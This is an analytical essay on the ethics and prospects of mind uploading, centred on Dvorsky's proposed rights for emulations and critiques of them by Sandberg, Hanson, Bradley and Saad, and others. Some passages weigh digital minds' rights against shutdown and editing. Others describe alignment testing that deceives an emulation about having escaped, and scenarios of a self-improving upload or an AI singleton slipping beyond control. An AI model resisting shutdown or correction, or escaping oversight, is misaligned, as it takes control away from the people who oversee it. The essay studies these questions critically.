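| To copy itself or not | No | Yes | Yes | Forced copying, or a ban on copying |
| To keep its mental states private | Yes | Yes | Yes | Others reading its thoughts |
| To self-determination | Yes | Yes | No | Others deciding how it lives |

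Dvorsky does not explain why he dropped ownership of source code, but the change is probably an improvement. Property can be sold or seized, so an upload that owned its code might lose it to creditors. Rights against editing and copying protect the same interest without making the mind property. These rights do not settle who owns the original brain scan, a question the 2013 article raises but does not answer.

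"Source code" is also an odd term for what an emulation needs to protect. The program that simulates neurons could be the same for everybody. The data, such as the strengths of trillions of connections, would make one upload Maya and another her neighbour. Maya might learn as little about herself from reading that data as a patient learns from a brain scan, but anyone who could change it could change her.

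These rights closely match the dangers in Dvorsky's eighth obstacle, hacking and abuse. He writes that each upload would need a personal firewall against being reprogrammed, spied on, deleted or copied, and that the attacker might be another upload, a rogue AI or the government. The rights cover all these dangers, but they would be hard to enforce. Sandberg, quoted by Chomanski, warns that emulations could face "undetectable violations such as illicit copying". A thief who copies Maya leaves her intact, so she may never find out. If the police find the stolen copy, they cannot simply delete it, because it is another mind with its own right against shutdown.

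Chomanski argues that protecting emulations depends mainly on designing the right institutions. Under the definition he starts from, a person is vulnerable when she needs something to flourish and can get it from only one other party, who is free to refuse. An upload on a single company's servers meets all these conditions. It becomes less vulnerable if many independent hosts can run it, and he favours competing institutions over one central authority. Competition would help only if an upload could leave a bad host, so the right against confinement, which both later lists omit, seems worth restoring.

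A larger gap concerns whom the rights cover. Dvorsky's argument begins with damaged animals, but his 2013 list is for "fully conscious human and human-like emulations", so it does not cover the mangled mouse. In 2017 he added a lower tier, in which simple emulations would receive protections like those of laboratory animals, which he admits are often flimsy. He also wrote that people should consider giving a machine human rights only after they have learned to measure its consciousness, but in 2013 he had said that consciousness cannot be measured. Anyone who held both views would postpone the rights forever. Sandberg's presumption avoids this problem because it does not require measuring consciousness first.

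### Learning by building

Dvorsky's method of understanding consciousness by creating it raises another difficulty. In the Harvard talk he quoted the physicist Richard Feynman's remark that "what I cannot create, I cannot understand", and joked that researchers should therefore build a cyborg duck. If the duck were conscious, building and testing it would be an experiment on a conscious being. Researchers using this method couldn't first learn how to avoid harming the duck, because they would have to build it to understand it.

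Dvorsky reports that Sandberg noticed a similar circular problem. Virtual animals could replace real ones in the laboratory only once they were accurate, but making them accurate will probably require tests on real animals. Sandberg also doesn't expect argument to settle whether software can suffer. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he suggests making a human emulation and asking it whether it is conscious and in pain. "We have to build these systems," he says. Dvorsky had already dismissed that kind of testimony in 2013.

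Consent could break the circle for humans. Most of Dvorsky's 2013 rights allow for it, since they forbid shutdown and editing only against the upload's will. The right against experiments has no such clause, and adding one would let a volunteer agree to tests. Deciding whose consent counts would be harder. Maya could consent before her scan, but if the upload is a different person, she would have consented on someone else's behalf. The upload could confirm the decision when it woke, if the scan had not damaged its ability to decide. Mice, which would be emulated before humans, cannot consent.

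A less absolute rule would work better. Medical researchers may study young children, who cannot consent either, if the risks are very small or the child stands to benefit. A similar standard would let researchers observe an emulated animal in comfortable conditions and repair its faults, but not injure it to see what happened. This would slow the research without stopping it, though switching on the first emulated animal would still carry a risk.

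### Shutdown when copies are cheap

Dvorsky's wording of a right against shutdown covers several cases that a workable law would have to treat differently. For biological people, stopping and dying go together, but an upload could pause for a year and then resume, having missed only what happened outside. It could also lose its running copy and restart from last night's backup. Sandberg calls this a "partial death", which erases the memories made since the backup and may be much less bad than an ordinary death. Only deleting every copy would clearly resemble killing.

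The right also causes problems when combined with the right to copy oneself. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* describes quick, easy and exact copying as one of the most basic features of software. If an upload copied itself once a day and every copy did the same, they would number more than a billion after thirty days. Under Dvorsky's list, nobody could switch any of them off against its will, and somebody would have to pay for the hardware. Sandberg adds that a person could use copies of themselves to cast extra votes. At least one of the two rights needs a limit, and the natural limit is to let an upload copy itself only if it can provide for the copy.

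Damaged emulations raise the problem even if nobody copies them. BioEdge quotes Sandberg's worry that if doctors are not allowed to end the life of a comparable human patient, researchers are not allowed to switch off the emulation either. Laboratories could accumulate large numbers of "patients" who need resources and have no realistic prospect of a cure. Storing them would stop any suffering, but a mind that nobody ever restarts is not obviously better off than a dead one.

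The economist Robin Hanson had described a drawback of such protections years earlier. Hanson (1999), in *Re: Human rights?*, imagines uploads who borrow money to rent their hardware and cannot repay the loan. If the law forbids evicting them, lenders will make fewer loans and fewer uploads will exist.

Hanson makes the same kind of objection to Dvorsky's list in *Random Rights Are Bad* on Overcoming Bias, singling out time-rate rights. Sandberg defends these rights because people running at very different speeds cannot take part in the same society. At a thousandth of normal speed, an hour's conversation would take the upload about six weeks of outside time. At a million times normal speed, a friend's one-second pause would feel like eleven days. Hanson replies that the cost of running an upload is roughly proportional to its speed. Requiring real-time speed could make a very slow life a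 thousand times more expensive, so fewer people would get to live one. He compares this to a law requiring food trucks to provide waiters and tablecloths, which would put them out of business.

The objection is a strong argument against requiring uploads to run at a particular speed. But Sandberg's paper, as Hanson quotes it, proposes giving emulations "access to real-time interaction", which an upload could decline. Hanson also assumes that uploads would usually negotiate the terms of each new life, and he agrees that nobody should force them into lives they didn't choose. An upload whose employer controls its hardware has little power to negotiate. Letting it waive its rights would help only if it could refuse to waive them without being switched off.

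### Detecting suffering and making minds safe

The philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley propose a way to prevent digital suffering called Access, Monitor, Prevent. They would allow an advanced digital mind only if a perfect gradual upload could in principle turn a normally functioning human brain into it. Suppose such an upload were possible, but the resulting digital mind saw green where the human saw red. Engineers could then switch a person back and forth between two neighbouring stages on either side of the change. An apple would flip between red and green in her experience while she calmly went on describing it as red. Saad and Bradley find that implausible, so they conclude that the digital mind must have experiences much like the human's. Researchers could then monitor it for the signs that accompany suffering in humans and keep it out of states that show those signs.

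This strategy is more precise than Sandberg's presumption, but much more restrictive. It would rule out painkillers that work by deleting the pain system, because the altered mind would no longer be close enough to a normal human one for the argument to apply. Researchers would have to shield the mind from painful experiences instead. The strategy would also forbid Dvorsky's mangled mouse and any mangled human emulation, so researchers would break the rule while trying to develop an acceptable human emulation unless they got the first one right.

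In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) describe a conflict that would remain even if researchers could detect suffering perfectly. Alignment means giving an AI system goals that fit human values, so that it does not become dangerous. Bradley and Saad imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds in 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Her early states resemble dreaming or psychosis. Once she can think clearly, the company tricks her into believing that she has escaped, watches what she does, erases her memory and adjusts her mind whenever she chooses badly. It also tests whether her values survive bereavement and betrayal. One stage lasts about ten million years for her but less than two years outside.

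Bradley and Saad identify ten ways the company plausibly wrongs Emma, most of which violate something on Dvorsky's lists. Deleting unwanted versions of her breaches the right against shutdown, rewriting her beliefs breaches the right against manipulation, and constantly monitoring her breaches her privacy. Giving her unhindered access to her own code could also expose the deceptions the tests depend on. Dvorsky cannot avoid the conflict between these rights and safety by giving up safety measures, because he too wants rules against uploads that grow too powerful.

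Bradley and Saad raise three objections to the idea that the company could make up for the harm by giving Emma a great deal of pleasure. First, companies are unlikely to pay for this, just as most shoppers do not pay extra for meat from animals that lived well. Second, a benefit does not cancel a wrong, so someone who helps a colleague get a raise may not then punch her. Third, pleasure for the final Emma does nothing for the earlier versions that the company deleted. Bradley and Saad do not claim that ethical alignment is impossible, or that Emma's story is a forecast. They conclude that developers should delay creating such minds until they have resolved these problems, which is closer to Metzinger's moratorium than to Dvorsky's bill of rights.

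## What does Dvorsky hope uploading would do for humanity?

In his mid-2013 io9 article, Dvorsky wrote that the point of protecting emulated minds is "to get to the future in a moral way". He assumed that this future was worth reaching. About six months later, in the supercomputer article, he described what an individual would gain from that future. In 2020 he argued that digital life could help the species survive.

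### What an upload would gain

In the supercomputer article, Dvorsky assumes that uploading will work and considers what life would then be like. Some of the benefits are small. An upload would never have to brush its teeth, and it would not need sleep or sex unless it programmed itself to. For many people, he writes, the main appeal would be "virtual immortality". If the computer escaped the dying Sun, its inhabitants could live until the Big Rip tears the universe apart, which he expects in 22 billion years. The Big Rip is only one hypothesis about how the universe might end. More immediately, somebody would have to keep the hardware running for all that time.

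Uploads could also think faster than biological people, and Dvorsky says this would give them more subjective time before the universe runs down. At a thousand times human speed, a calendar year would feel like a thousand years. But the faster mind would use energy about a thousand times as fast, so an upload with a fixed supply would have no more experiences in total than a slower one.

John Smart, the futurist Dvorsky interviewed, suggests that people could send copies of themselves to work on hard problems or try out different life choices, then merge with them later. Merging would be much harder than copying. Two copies that lived apart for a year would have stored different memories by changing many of the same synapses, and nobody knows how to combine the two sets of changes.

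Dvorsky also imagines uploads editing themselves to gain better memory and attention, new emotions, and "designer psychologies" that would let someone perceive the world as a different kind of person does. Safety mechanisms could keep an upload from sinking into depression or perpetual bliss, "unless that's precisely what the upload is seeking". That exception is risky, because an upload in perpetual bliss might never want to leave it. SelfAwarePatterns complains that the article barely considers how radically such changes could alter our conceptions of self. After a thousand years of editing, an upload might have so little in common with the person who was scanned that it would be odd to say that person had lived a thousand years.

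Uploads could also live in virtual worlds with weaker gravity or extra dimensions, and visit the physical world in robot bodies. An upload used to running a million times faster than a human would miss more than a century at home for every hour it spent outside. Dvorsky also expects uploads to communicate by a kind of telepathy, which he thinks would be easy because they would all be in the same computer. But sharing a computer wouldn't solve what he says is the main problem, which is translating between brains that represent the same idea differently.

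Dvorsky argues that billions or even trillions of uploads would burden the planet far less than people with bodies do, but he does not give the numbers this claim depends on. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while world energy use comes to a little over 2,000 watts per person. An upload would save energy, then, if its hardware used less than about a hundred times as much power as a brain. But a trillion uploads running on 20 watts each would use about 20 trillion watts, roughly what all of humanity uses now.

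SelfAwarePatterns also objects that the article assumes people would have all the processing power they wanted. Dvorsky says uploads would worry about "obstacles to sufficient processing power", but most of the benefits he describes require plenty of it. Soon afterwards, he interviewed Robin Hanson for Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, and Hanson described a world in which uploads do not have plenty of processing power.

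Hanson expects employers to train one excellent lawyer and make a billion copies. Competition between copies would push wages down to little more than the cost of the hardware and a small share of the cost of training. A copy that works for eight hours and then ends needs a third of the computing time of one that also rests for sixteen, so he predicts that most workers would be short-lived copies. Others might retire to a slow, cheap life of leisure. Thieves could also steal a copy and torture it for secrets.

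Hanson assumes light regulation, partly because it is easier to analyse, and he thinks places with stricter rules would lose business. His forecast and Dvorsky's article both assume cheap copying, and they differ mainly over who controls the computer. Dvorsky's uploads can use as much computing power as they like, while Hanson's have to work to pay their way. Dvorsky ended the interview by writing that a digital utopia "has never seemed more elusive".

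### Spreading out to survive

The 2020 Gizmodo essay is about human survival. Dvorsky lists nuclear war, climate change, engineered pandemics, artificial superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology, and writes that each new threat will raise the odds of self-destruction "by orders of magnitude". This is an exaggeration. If one threat has a 5% chance of destroying humanity in a century, a second independent threat of the same size raises the total to just under 10%, and ten such threats raise it to about 40%, which is still high enough to support his argument.

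Dvorsky next argues that a single disaster could kill us all because everyone lives on one planet. He wants people to deal with the climate first, then learn to live off Earth, and then split into groups that head in different directions, even if they lose contact forever. He calls this Distributed Humanity. A war or a pathogen that destroyed one group would not reach the others.

Dvorsky also sees a weakness in the plan, which he calls convergent risks. Isolated groups might develop along similar lines and make the same fatal mistake, such as building a dangerous superintelligence, without being able to warn each other. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose there are n groups, and each has an independent chance q of dying out. Suppose there is also a chance c that all of them make the same fatal mistake. The chance that everyone dies is then:

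P = c + (1 − c)qⁿ

If ten groups each have a 50% chance of failing and share no mistake, the chance that all of them fail is about 0.1%. If there is also a 10% chance of a shared mistake that ruins every group, the total rises to just over 10%, and adding a million more groups could not bring it below 10%. Spreading out is a good defence against local disasters, but not against mistakes that any technological civilisation is likely to make.

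Living in space would require artificial biospheres, and Dvorsky admits that nobody has built one that works. The Soviet BIOS-3 experiment relied too heavily on outside supplies. Biosphere 2, a $200 million project of the 1990s, suffered from low oxygen, acidic water and conflict among its inhabitants. Uploads would avoid this problem. In the supercomputer article, Dvorsky quotes the futurist Giulio Prisco, who argues that a crew of uploads would need no air, water, food or radiation shielding, so their starship could be much smaller and lighter.

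In the 2020 essay, Dvorsky proposes that whole civilisations could live inside supercomputers, each holding "potentially trillions upon trillions" of brain emulations. He mentions two hypothetical designs, planet-sized Jupiter Brains and larger Matrioshka Brains powered by stars. The computers might run best somewhere cold, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls with temperature. People could then duplicate the computers and scatter them across the galaxy, which Dvorsky calls Distributed Posthumanity.

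Duplication would make convergent risks worse. Two copies of the same supercomputer would start with the same minds, software and hidden faults, so they would be more likely to fail in the same way than separate groups of biological settlers, who would have different members and histories.

The essay also proposes sending uploads between settlements as data, but a ship would first have to carry each relay station into place at much less than the speed of light. Once the stations were working, the settlements would no longer be isolated. They could warn one another of danger, but some disasters could also spread between them, because a hostile program could use the same route as the travellers.

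Dvorsky writes that going digital would "dramatically" improve our chances of long-term survival, but later in the same essay he admits that nobody is sure whether digital life is "actually safer or saner than biological existence". The second statement is easier to defend, because uploads would be immune to pandemics and famine but would depend completely on their hardware and on whoever controlled it.

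### How much of the universe should uploads use?

Dvorsky had discussed expansion into space about eight years earlier, in his debate with Annalee Newitz. They start from Nick Bostrom's suggestion that uploaded minds might eventually turn all the matter in the galaxy into hardware for themselves. Newitz sees a real ethical difference between doing that and using uploads to store people between bodies.

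Dvorsky predicts that uploads would enhance themselves and develop an "insatiable need for computational power". They would meet this need by turning more and more inert matter into computronium, a hypothetical material organised to compute as efficiently as possible.

Newitz replies that he makes them sound like five-year-olds, or Darth Vader. Newitz argues that beings that intelligent would know that consuming a star could destroy a civilisation that depended on it, and would either not care or be ethical enough to limit their own intelligence and expansion.

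Dvorsky answers that expansion might be their highest ethical calling. They might adopt a form of utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being, and conclude that they should create as much life as possible. They would then rearrange "useless matter" into "giant, happy brains".

This answer does not fully meet Newitz's objection, because a star that supports someone else's planet is not useless. A utilitarian who only adds up well-being might still destroy an inhabited planet if its matter could support a trillion happy uploads instead of ten billion people. The argument also works only if creating a happy person is a benefit in the same way as helping someone who already exists. Many philosophers reject that claim, and without it there is little reason to fill the galaxy with new minds.

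Dvorsky then partly concedes the point, accepting that uploads might leave some planets, civilisations and large regions of space alone, and that even they might have to impose limits. He mentions the Great Silence, the absence of visible signs of advanced civilisations in the sky, as possible support. This is weak evidence of restraint, since the sky would look the same if no such civilisations existed. He adds that "physics will still be physics", but physical limits would apply whether or not uploads were ethical, and Newitz was asking them to stop before they reached those limits.

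Survival alone would not require unlimited expansion. In the model above, the first few independent groups provide most of the protection, so Distributed Posthumanity could work with a modest number of settlements and leave most of the galaxy untouched. A duty to create as much life as possible would require expansion to continue for as long as it could add more life.

Dvorsky ends the exchange by warning of a separate danger, that some superhuman AIs might not be conscious or capable of reflection and might simply pursue whatever goal they had been given. If that goal involved converting the universe into something else, nobody could reason or bargain with them. Newitz's appeal to ethics might at least work on uploads, because they would begin with human values.

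### Uploads and the singularity

Uploads are also one possible route to the singularity, a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes change too fast to predict. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists replicating a human brain in great detail and developing intelligent algorithms by hand as routes to superintelligence. An emulation of an ordinary brain would be no cleverer than the original, but at a thousand times human speed it could do a year's thinking in about nine hours. It could also copy itself to form a research team. If the team found a way to improve its members, they could use their new abilities to look for further improvements.

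Dvorsky prefers to define the singularity as an intelligence explosion with several, possibly competing, lines of machine intelligence. In Gizmodo's *7 Totally Unexpected Outcomes That Could Follow the Singularity*, he says it could also be a society of competing uploads or humanity's conversion to digital life. One of his seven outcomes is a "singleton", a single power that secretly controls the world through surveillance, lie detection and mind control. He suggests that either an advanced AI or a "transcending mind upload" might become one.

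In the supercomputer article, Dvorsky warns that enhancing uploads' intelligence could drive them insane or produce an "out-of-control transcending upload". He does not define a transcending upload, but he seems to mean one that improves itself until nobody can control it. In his mid-2013 article, he proposes "negative rights" to reduce the risk. This name is confusing, because a negative right is normally a right to be left alone, whereas Dvorsky needs restrictions on what uploads may do to themselves. Strict enough restrictions would also limit the faster thinking, copying and self-improvement that he promotes as benefits.

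Recent progress in AI makes this route to the singularity look less likely. In the 2014 interview, Hanson estimated that at its past rate of progress, AI would need two to four centuries to match people in most of the areas the field was working on, so he expected emulations to take over the work first. Belkin (2026), in *Lena, or the road not taken*, points out that AI already matches or exceeds fictional uploads at many of the tasks mentioned in their stories, including translation and software development. He doubts that there will ever be economic demand for simulated human brains. If he is right, the main reason to create Hanson's billion lawyers disappears, but so does a commercial reason to develop uploading at all. If uploads do arrive, more capable AI will probably already exist.

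### Why preserve humanity this way?

Denyse O'Leary, a journalist who writes about faith and science, criticised the 2020 essay in *Are We Doomed Unless We Get Ourselves Digitized?*, published by Mind Matters. Mind Matters belongs to a centre that defends human exceptionalism, a view Dvorsky opposes. O'Leary argues that ordinary technology is steadily improving life, so the obsession with doom is odd. She also says Dvorsky gives no goal that could inspire people to pursue uploading, except to exist indefinitely as "a string of code", and asks whom we would be preserving civilisation for.

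Her first point is weak, because better prostheses and fewer famines do not make a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic less likely. Her question about the goal is better. Dvorsky says that prolonging life indefinitely is good if we enter "a benign mode of existence", but hardly describes what would make it benign. He would presumably answer that uploading preserves civilisation for the people living in it. That answer works only if uploads are conscious, since otherwise there would be nobody living in the civilisation that the supercomputers preserved.

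Mind Matters' *Epitaph for Transhumanism* (2022) objects that we would die in the process of uploading. Whether we would depends on which theory of personal identity is correct, and the objection is more serious for someone who wants to live forever than for someone who wants humanity to have descendants. The article also treats transhumanism as Dvorsky's substitute religion. His August 2022 essay for Gizmodo gives this some support, since he recalls that he was a regular churchgoer until the attacks of 11 September 2001 and that the period afterwards led him to secular Buddhism and transhumanism. But how he came to his beliefs does not show whether they are true.

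By then he had become more cautious. He still expected the technologies to arrive, but he wrote that he barely covered transhumanism any more, and that it seemed "a bit premature" to praise radically longer lives before people had secure rights over their own bodies and minds.

A further objection is that any suffering would grow with the size of the civilisations he imagines. Carrigan, in *The millions of instances of (accidental) torture*, quotes a warning about trial-and-error uploading from Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever*. Even a small mismatch between the signals the brain gets from the eyes and ears feels awful, like seasickness, and developers could inflict such feelings on thousands or millions of sentient beings before getting the process right.

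Even if uploading succeeded, many uploads could suffer. If one in ten thousand were miserable, a population of a trillion would include a hundred million miserable people. Copying could make the proportion much higher, since a billion copies of a mind with a hidden source of pain would all have it. Engineers could copy a repair just as easily, but they would have to notice the fault first. If that took them a week, an upload running at a thousand times human speed would have experienced about nineteen years of pain.
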